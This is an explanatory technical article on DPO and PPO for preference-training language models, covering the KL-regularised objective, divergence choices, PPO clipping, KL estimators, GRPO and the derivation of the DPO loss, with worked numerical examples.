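# DPO and PPO for aligning language models, and the effect of the divergence in their objectives

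## Preference training and the ways to measure distance between models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are two methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. Both start from a model that can already answer questions, learn from human judgements about which of two answers is better, and keep the model close to where it started. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI, introduced PPO as a general algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), mostly from Stanford, showed how to train on the human judgements directly, without reinforcement learning.

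In their standard forms, DPO and PPO share one objective, which rewards the model for good responses and penalizes its reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. The penalty therefore cannot explain why the two methods sometimes produce different models. The difference must come from how each method searches for the optimum and what data it uses. The effect of replacing reverse KL with another divergence is a separate question that applies to both methods.

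### From a language model to a reward model

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, hence the letter π. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, so training cannot raise one without lowering others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses exactly 100 tokens long. That is far too many to list, so any average over responses has to be estimated from a sample.

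After pretraining, a model has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. A frozen copy of the resulting model then usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, from which developers measure how far later training moves the model.

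Rafailov and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations are often harder to collect than comparisons, so the next stage uses preference pairs. The SFT model generates two responses to one prompt, and a labeller marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe the field followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

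A pair records only which response won. To get from wins to scores, both methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which every response has a reward r(x, y) and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an equivalent model in which random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each reward separately and the response with the larger total wins. The model is an approximation. It gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent a judge who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to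 A. Since only gaps matter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of reward. DPO's derivation relies on this property.

A reward model is a network that learns the scores from preference pairs. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labellers' choices,

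L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))],

where y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and E the average over the dataset. A reward model that scores the two equally pays 0.69 on that pair. If it favours the chosen response by 2 it pays 0.13, and if it favours the rejected one by 2 it pays 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. PPO needs this network as a separate component. DPO minimises the same loss with the language model itself standing in for the reward model.

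### The shared objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the objective for the language model is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and over responses that the trained model π itself produces. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near its training data, which consists of responses much like those of the SFT model. Its errors can be large elsewhere, and maximising the score favours responses that it overrates. The score then keeps rising while actual quality peaks and falls, which is usually called over-optimization. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues observed this. They split a preference dataset in two, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model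 against only one of them. The other reward model's score also rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the improvements stopped carrying over. The test probably understates the problem because it cannot detect errors common to both halves. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves the variety of the model's responses and keeps it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

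The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the distribution that maximises reward minus penalty is the target policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective for one prompt:

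E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z + β · E[log(π*/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref)] = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the maximum is at π = π*. Rafailov and colleagues prove the result in a similar way, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the last line as an exact identity. The identity also holds away from the maximum, so any model π falls short of the best possible value by β times its reverse KL divergence from the target.

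Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and nobody can compute it for a real model. It cancels, however, from the ratio of any two responses:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

This ratio shows how strongly the objective favors responses with higher reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the better response is 2.7 times as likely as the other under the target. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, it is about 22,000 times as likely. If the two rewards are equal, the ratio is the same as under the reference model for any β.

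### Forward KL, reverse KL and the wider family

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)),

summed over all y. It averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over draws from P, so the order of the arguments matters. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The words "forward" and "reverse" make sense only relative to a distribution that stays fixed while the other one changes. Reverse KL puts the trained model first, as in KL(π‖π_ref), and averages over the trained model's own responses. Forward KL puts the fixed distribution first, as in KL(π_ref‖π), and averages over responses from that distribution.

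*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which studies the several estimators in use, notes that the exact reverse KL is intractable. Training runs therefore estimate it by sampling a response from the current model, π, and subtracting the response's log-probability under the reference model, π_ref, from its log-probability under π. Estimating the forward KL would require responses from the reference model instead.

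The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), unlike KL, stays the same when the two models are swapped. It is the average of KL(π‖M) and KL(π_ref‖M), where M = ½(π + π_ref) is the average of the two distributions. Its value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats.

All of these belong to one family, the f-divergences. Write u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the probability ratio, the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. An f-divergence averages some function of this ratio over the reference model's responses:

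D_f(π, π_ref) = E[f(u)], with f convex and f(1) = 0

An f-divergence is the average of f(u) under the reference model, where u is the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The average of u is always 1, so because f is convex, the divergence is never below f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] gives JSD. Wang and colleagues also list total variation, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|, and the α-divergences, which vary continuously between the two KL directions, among others. Their function for JSD omits the factor ½, so their values are twice the usual ones, and a given β in their formula penalises divergence twice as strongly.

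A prompt with two possible responses illustrates how much these measures can differ. Suppose the reference model gives each response probability 0.5, and training changes these probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02. The trained model is the exact optimum of the shared objective when the rewards differ by about 3.9β. The ratios are u = 1.96 for the favoured response and 0.04 for the other. The reverse KL is 0.98 · log 1.96 + 0.02 · log 0.04, or about 0.60 nats. The forward KL, which weights both responses equally, is 1.27 nats. The table also shows what happens as the probability of the second response falls to zero.

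| Divergence from (0.5, 0.5), in nats | Trained model (0.98, 0.02) | Trained model (0.998, 0.002) | Trained model (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | 1.27 | 2.42 | infinite |
| JSD | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Once the probability of the second response is down to 0.02, dropping it entirely adds very little to the reverse KL. In general, if a model drops responses that hold a share m of the reference model's probability and scales up the rest in proportion, its reverse KL from the reference model is −log(1 − m). Dropping nine tenths of the reference model's probability therefore gives a reverse KL of only 2.3 nats. Under forward KL, the penalty for the same change is prohibitively large.

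Reverse KL becomes the larger penalty when the model takes up a response that the reference model had nearly ruled out. Moving the probabilities of two responses from (0.98, 0.02) to (0.5, 0.5) gives a reverse KL of 1.27 nats and a forward KL of 0.60 nats. This suits the purpose of the penalty fairly well, because the reward model has had the least training on responses the reference model would almost never write.

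### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Papers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering" (or "mode-covering"), where a mode is a peak of a distribution. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the usual definition. When one fits a distribution to a target with several peaks, a mode-seeking fit captures one of them and a mode-covering fit captures them all. Both labels describe fitting a restricted model to a fixed target.

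When a single bell curve is fitted to a target made of two equal bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at −4 and +4, the best fit depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The best fit by forward KL is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 4.1, so it covers both peaks but puts much of its probability in the empty middle. The best fit by reverse KL sits almost exactly on one peak and ignores the other. The wide curve has a forward KL of 0.72 nats, compared with 15.3 for the narrow one, and a reverse KL of 2.1, compared with 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), on training image-generating diffusion models, traces the difference to individual terms of the sum. Where the model's probability is zero and the target's is not, the forward KL term is infinite and the reverse KL term is zero.

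SFT raises the log-probability of a fixed set of answers, which is the same as minimising the forward KL from the data to the model. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), this keeps the model's range of possible outputs broad. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer in the data, but a language model never assigns exactly zero probability to anything, so in practice the penalty is large but finite.

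The contrast between forward and reverse KL disappears if the model is flexible enough to match the target, because both reach zero at the same place. The match need not be perfect. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL below δ in either direction keeps every probability within √(δ/2) of the target's. *TMPO* derives this bound for forward KL and incorrectly presents it as a guarantee that reverse KL cannot offer. The choice of direction matters when the fit is poor, either because the model is too limited or because training stopped early.

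It is doubtful that these labels also apply to the penalty. Wang and colleagues apply them when they attribute the low diversity of preference-trained models to the mode-seeking behaviour of the reverse KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) object in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the penalty does not fit the model to a fixed target. Training moves the model toward π*, and the penalty helps determine what π* is. With a weak penalty, they argue, both KL directions tend to specify a target with nearly all its probability in one high-reward region, so a model that matches the target perfectly will have little diversity. The ratio formula above supports this for reverse KL: at β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 is enough to all but eliminate the weaker response, even when the model fits the target exactly.

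### Three places where a divergence can enter

Much of the confusion about DPO, PPO and KL comes from running together three different comparisons, each with its own pair of distributions.

The penalty in the objective compares the trained model with the reference model and helps determine the target policy. In standard DPO and PPO, this penalty is KL(π‖π_ref). Lambert describes this kind of KL penalty as still the most popular way to restrain the model in 2026.

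The distance to the target policy compares the trained model with π*. It does not appear in the objective, but every method reduces some form of it during training, and its direction can differ between methods that share a penalty. The identity in the proof shows that maximising the shared objective directly minimises KL(π‖π*), which is a reverse KL, like the penalty. The two directions match only when the penalty is a reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues analysed the objective with a forward KL penalty and found that its gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any target, and that its optimum is a different distribution, which need not cover all the good responses.

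PPO limits each update by comparing the new model with the model just before the update, π_old, rather than with the reference model. This is meant to keep a single step from changing the model too much based on one batch of samples. Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty for this, KL(π_old‖π), with the policies in the reverse order from the reference penalty. They got better results by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. Their paper also writes β for the coefficient of this KL term, but it is unrelated to the β of the shared objective. When a PPO run on a language model takes only one gradient step per batch, which Lambert says is common, the clipping never takes effect, and the penalty towards the reference model limits the change instead.

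## How PPO trains a model against a reward model

PPO improves a language model by trial and error. The model samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The process repeats with the updated model and a new batch of prompts. Sampling is necessary because text consists of discrete tokens, so the reward's gradient can't be backpropagated through an answer to the model's parameters.

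### One training step

At the start of each step, the current model writes a response to each prompt in the batch. This version of the model is called π_old for the rest of the step, and the training program stores the probability it gave each token. The reward model then gives each response one score. Developers usually cap response length, which can cut responses off mid-sentence, and reward models give unpredictable scores to such text. Lambert therefore advises scoring only the responses that end properly and giving the rest a length penalty.

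The KL penalty comes next. Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model is a sum with one term per token. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, implementations usually charge each token its own term and add the reward model's score at the end of the response:

r_t = −β · log(π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)), plus r(x, y) at the last token

Here π(y_t) is short for the probability of token t given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a three-token response with log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, a score of 2 and β = 0.1, the token rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 1.90, which add up to 1.87. The second token has a small positive reward because its probability is lower under the trained model than under the reference model.

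These rewards do not yet show which tokens deserve the credit, since nearly everything arrives at the end. PPO uses a second network for this, the value network, which predicts at each point in the response how much reward is still to come. If V_t is its prediction just before token t, then

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

measures how much better things look after the token than before it. The advantage of a token combines its own δ with those of later tokens:

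A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

The general formula also discounts future rewards, but language-model training almost always omits the discount because the score applies to the whole response. With λ = 0, the advantage depends entirely on the value network's next prediction. With λ = 1, it equals the reward that followed minus the network's prediction, which is free of the network's errors but noisier. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common setting for λ.

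Suppose the value network predicted 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8 before the three tokens above. The δ values are −0.35, 0.62 and 0.10. With λ = 0, the first token has an advantage of −0.35, because the prediction fell after it. With λ = 1, its advantage is 0.37, because the response's rewards summed to 1.87 and the network had predicted 1.5. With λ = 0.95, it is 0.33. Training can therefore make the same token more or less likely, depending on how much the advantage estimate relies on the value network.

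Subtracting the value network's prediction does not bias the update. The basic policy gradient is the average of A_t · ∇log π(y_t), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Because ∇log π(y_t) averages to zero over tokens sampled from the model, subtracting any number that depends only on the preceding text changes the noise in the update but not its average. The value network trains alongside the language model by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

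### The clipped update

Generating responses is slow, so Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated model. The step ratio ρ_t = π(y_t)/π_old(y_t) corrects for this by giving more weight to tokens that the new model produces more often. Maximising ρ_t · A_t without restraint can change the model far too much, so PPO maximises

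L = E[min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)],

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The paper suggests ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

The table follows one token that had probability 0.10 under π_old.

| New probability | ρ | Objective if A = +1 | Effect | Objective if A = −1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7 | pushes up | −0.8 | none |
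| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | pushes up | −1.0 | pushes down |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.2 | none | −1.3 | pushes down |

With a positive advantage, the objective's gradient is zero once the token's probability passes 0.12, so the token stops contributing to the update; with a negative advantage, this happens below 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token keeps contributing however far its probability has moved. The probability can leave the range despite clipping, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can move it further.

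Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty between successive policies, and −0.39 with neither. The last average is negative only because training on one task ended far below the random policy. The policies were small networks, with two layers of 64 units, trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about how much clipping matters for an already competent language model.

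### Limits on the step and on the total distance

Clipping does not limit the model's total change, because PPO updates π_old after every batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of 20 batches stays within the clipping range but ends up 38 times as likely as it was at the start. The KL penalty measures the total change from π_ref, so at β = 0.1 it would by then subtract about 0.36 from the reward each time the model used that token. But the penalty does not specifically prevent one very large step.

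The step ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping has no effect in runs that take only one step per batch. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but used only one for the 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable. DAPO, a later method for reasoning models, takes 16 gradient steps per batch, so clipping can matter a good deal there.

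### Estimating the KL penalty from samples

The log-ratio in the token reward is one of three common estimators of the KL divergence, which John Schulman described in a 2020 note. Write u for the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The estimators are

k1 = log u, k2 = ½(log u)², k3 = 1/u − 1 + log u.

Averaged over the trained model's own tokens, k1 gives exactly the reverse KL, but its individual values are often negative, which the divergence never is. k2 avoids negative values by squaring, but this introduces some bias. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) notes that one of the estimators is biased but accurate to second order when the two models are close, which describes k2. k3 has the correct average and is never negative. Its extra term, 1/u − 1, averages to zero and cancels much of the noise in log u when u is near 1.

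*A Comedy of Estimators* gives lower variance as the usual reason for preferring k3. That lower variance depends on the policy being close to the reference model. In the table, the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5. Each entry shows an estimator's average ± its standard deviation for a single sample.

| Estimator | Trained model (0.55, 0.45), exact KL 0.0050 | Trained model (0.98, 0.02), exact KL 0.60 |
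|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0050 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.54 |
| k2 | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.33 ± 0.69 |
| k3 | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 | 0.60 ± 2.88 |

For the close pair, k3 is about 150 times less noisy than k1. For the distant pair, k3 is about five times noisier than k1, because the rare token has a k3 value of 20.8.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimator with the right average can still train the model in the wrong direction. When the parameters change, the average of an estimator k changes for two reasons: the model samples different tokens, and k itself takes a different value for each token. The true gradient has a term for each:

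∇E[k] = E[k · ∇log π] + E[∇k]

The gradient of the expected KL penalty has two terms. The first comes from how the policy's parameters change the probability of sampling each response, and the second from how they change the penalty estimate for a given response. PPO puts the penalty in the reward, which training treats as a fixed number, so only the first term contributes. Other methods add the penalty directly to the loss, where only the second term contributes because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling. Whether the missing term matters depends on the estimator used for the penalty.

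For k1 the second term is zero on average, since ∇k1 = ∇log π. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the exact gradient of the reverse KL, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty. With k2 in the loss, the gradient is log u · ∇log π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that this gradient is correct when the samples come from the current model, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

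When k3 is used in the loss, its average gradient is −E[(1/u) · ∇log π]. Multiplying by 1/u turns an average over the trained model's tokens into an average over the reference model's tokens, so the result is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), at each position. A run described as using a reverse KL penalty can therefore apply a forward one at each token. The two are nearly equal while the models are close and differ more as training moves the model away from the reference. If k3 is used in the reward instead, the penalty's gradient is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, so the penalty partly rewards the model for lowering the probability of tokens that the reference model favours.

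*A Comedy of Estimators* tested four of these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with values of β from 0.05 to 1. The runs used a policy-gradient method that is simpler than PPO and has no value network.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient on current samples | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | reverse KL | stable, best scores |
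| k1 in loss | zero | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in reward | reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | full or partial collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | token-level forward KL | stable, lower scores |

At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. The instability results agree closely with the theory. The score gaps are harder to interpret because a lower β improved both methods, and the two penalties may differ in strength at the same β.

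Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the opposite for reasoning models, placing the penalty in the loss. With k1 in the reward, the penalty is sequence-level, so the penalty on each token includes the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. This is correct for the stated objective, since an early token influences what follows, but in a response of 10,000 tokens the first token's penalty includes 10,000 noisy terms. A token-level penalty in the loss includes only each token's own divergence. Zhang and Ba found that the sequence-level penalty did not help when responses were long and rewards reliable. The runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* that favoured it on current samples capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so both findings may hold.

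Reusing a batch creates a further error, because its tokens then come from π_old rather than the current policy π. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, show that the usual k3 penalty in the loss lacks the weight π/π_old needed to correct this. Multiplying k3 by this weight also corrects the gradient on the first step. The weight equals 1 there, but its derivative is ∇log π, which supplies the missing first term.

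### Memory and instability

A PPO run on a language model uses four networks: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. If each has 7 billion parameters at two bytes apiece, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes. The model being trained and the value network also need memory for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which usually take more space than the weights. The reference model and the reward model only produce outputs, so they don't need this extra memory.

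Rafailov and colleagues trace one source of instability to a term that PPO leaves out. Minimising the distance to the target policy π* amounts to maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where Z(x) is the normalising sum from the formula for π*. PPO maximises the same expression without β log Z(x). The term is the same for every response to a prompt, so omitting it leaves the optimum unchanged, but they argue that it can give the gradient high variance. The formula for π* shows why. At the optimum the full expression is zero for every response, so no sample pushes the model anywhere. Without the middle term, every response has the value β log Z(x). If that is 5, each sample pushes up the probability of whatever the model happened to write, and the pushes cancel only over many samples.

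A value network can remove this noise. At the optimum, its ideal prediction at the start of a response is exactly β log Z(x), which makes every advantage zero. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this but say that a value network can also be hard to train. They add that earlier work instead subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which is an estimate from a single sample. Their argument therefore applies to PPO to the extent that its value network is inaccurate, and is not an objection to reinforcement learning in general.

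InstructGPT initialised the value network from the reward model, which became the standard choice. Lambert notes that the choice of initialisation can have a large effect on performance. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to mean zero and variance one.

Another problem is that large runs generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and differences in numerical precision give the same model slightly different probabilities in each. These differences accumulate over long responses. To correct for this, several open-source training libraries now weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities and cap the weight. One library caps it at 2.

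### GRPO and current practice

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, removes the value network. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

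GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but puts the KL penalty in the loss, using the k3 estimator. Its standard form therefore applies the token-level forward KL described above, although the published objective is written with a reverse KL.

Dropping the value network saves memory and avoids a difficult training problem, but GRPO can no longer credit good steps more than bad ones within the same response. Its normalisation also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division, though Lambert cautions that this gives less weight to hard problems that the model answers correctly only once or twice, which may be the most useful ones. The standard loss also averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token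 answer.

Later methods keep the step ratio but change how they limit it. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, so the probability of rare but useful tokens rises slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28. CISPO clips the weight on each token's gradient instead of the objective, so every token still contributes to the update. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, averaged over its length.

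The KL penalty remains standard when a learned reward model supplies the score. For mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer, Lambert lists several reasoning models trained without the penalty, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1. Their developers wanted to train for longer and let the model move further from its starting point, and a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. Zhang and Ba keep a penalty but replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the model's recent weights, so the model can move any distance from its starting point if it does so gradually.

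Removing the penalty can make training unstable when the samples are outdated, as they often are in large systems that avoid leaving hardware idle. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with samples from several updates earlier. Training was unstable without a KL penalty and stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even at a β of 0.005.

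## How DPO trains a model directly on preference pairs

DPO replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with one loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. The loss uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to responses already in the dataset. These probabilities can be differentiated directly, so DPO avoids sampling responses during training, the step that makes PPO complicated.

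### From the optimum to a loss

PPO takes a reward and searches for the target policy π*. Rafailov and colleagues use the formula for π* in the other direction, to find the reward that would make a given policy optimal. The proof of that formula already used the result:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute for any response, but the second contains the intractable sum Z(x). Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term, which is the same for every response to a prompt, cancels:

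p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

This predicts the labellers' choices from the target policy alone. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusts it until the predictions fit the data. With r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the model's implicit reward, the loss is

L = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r))].

The DPO loss is the same loss used to train a reward model, with r̂ in place of the separate network. It has no penalty term, and the reference model appears only in the ratio inside r̂. Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for rankings of more than two responses, where Z(x) also cancels.

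For each pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the trained model and the reference model. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its two log-probabilities once and store them. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this halves peak memory. For models with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights then take 14 gigabytes, compared with 56 for PPO's four networks.

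The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Developers often reuse public datasets that another model generated, and in that case Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. Lambert recalls that after the paper appeared in May 2023, people took until the autumn to find settings that worked, most importantly surprisingly low learning rates. DPO remains in use. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a mixture that includes it.

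### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · E[σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) · (∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x))].

The last bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response.

In one example pair, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, so training has made the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The table compares this pair with three others.

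| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| +12 | −10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

At this β the weight falls slowly, so a pair keeps changing the model long after the model ranks the two responses correctly. The weight reaches 0.1 only when the log-ratios are 22 apart, which means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by more than three billion. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a difference this large over a few hundred tokens.

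The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted loss that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, and on summarization the model ended up repeating a single word.

A pair is ranked correctly if training has shifted the odds towards the chosen response, relative to the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may still be more likely to produce the rejected response, because the comparison is between probability ratios. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one. A gap of 5 between the log-ratios, as in the worked pair, would multiply the odds of the chosen response by 148, but the rejected response would still be almost seven times as likely.

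### Which rewards a language model can express

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward can represent any preferences that a reward model can, as long as β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. This holds even though a reward model can output any number for any response, while the implicit reward has to come from probabilities that add up to 1.

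Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same target policy, because the difference cancels when the probabilities are normalised. By the theorem, every group of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the group gives this reward. Since β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the result is still in the group, and by the formula for π* it equals β log(π*/π_ref).

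Suppose the reference model gives two responses probability 0.5 each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then log Z is 0.62, and subtracting it from each reward gives shifted rewards of 0.38 and −0.62, which still differ by 1. The policy corresponding to these shifted rewards gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and it is also the target policy for the original rewards.

Each group contains only one such reward. If two policies expressed equivalent rewards, then for each prompt, one policy's probabilities would equal the other's multiplied by a constant. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the constant must be 1 and the policies must be identical. DPO therefore fixes the absolute level of reward, which preference data doesn't determine, at the level where the policy can be calculated directly from the reward.

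The theorem concerns probability distributions in general. It guarantees that a suitable π exists, but not that a particular neural network can represent it.

### When DPO and PPO have the same optimum

DPO and PPO have the same optimum when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the data covers the possible responses, the model is flexible enough, and training reaches the optimum. Papers often state this less precisely, saying that the two methods optimise the same objective.

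Wills and colleagues give an exact test for the Bradley-Terry condition. For any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must add up to zero. Circular preferences fail this test, but so do some preferences that rank the responses in a consistent order. If labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under Bradley-Terry they must prefer A to C 84% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 70% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates, and a larger model doesn't help. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C.

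A failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption does not alone give DPO and PPO different optima, because a reward model trained on the same labels has the same misfit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optima coincide whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite and PPO uses them. Both methods still need Bradley-Terry to hold to recover what the labellers actually prefer.

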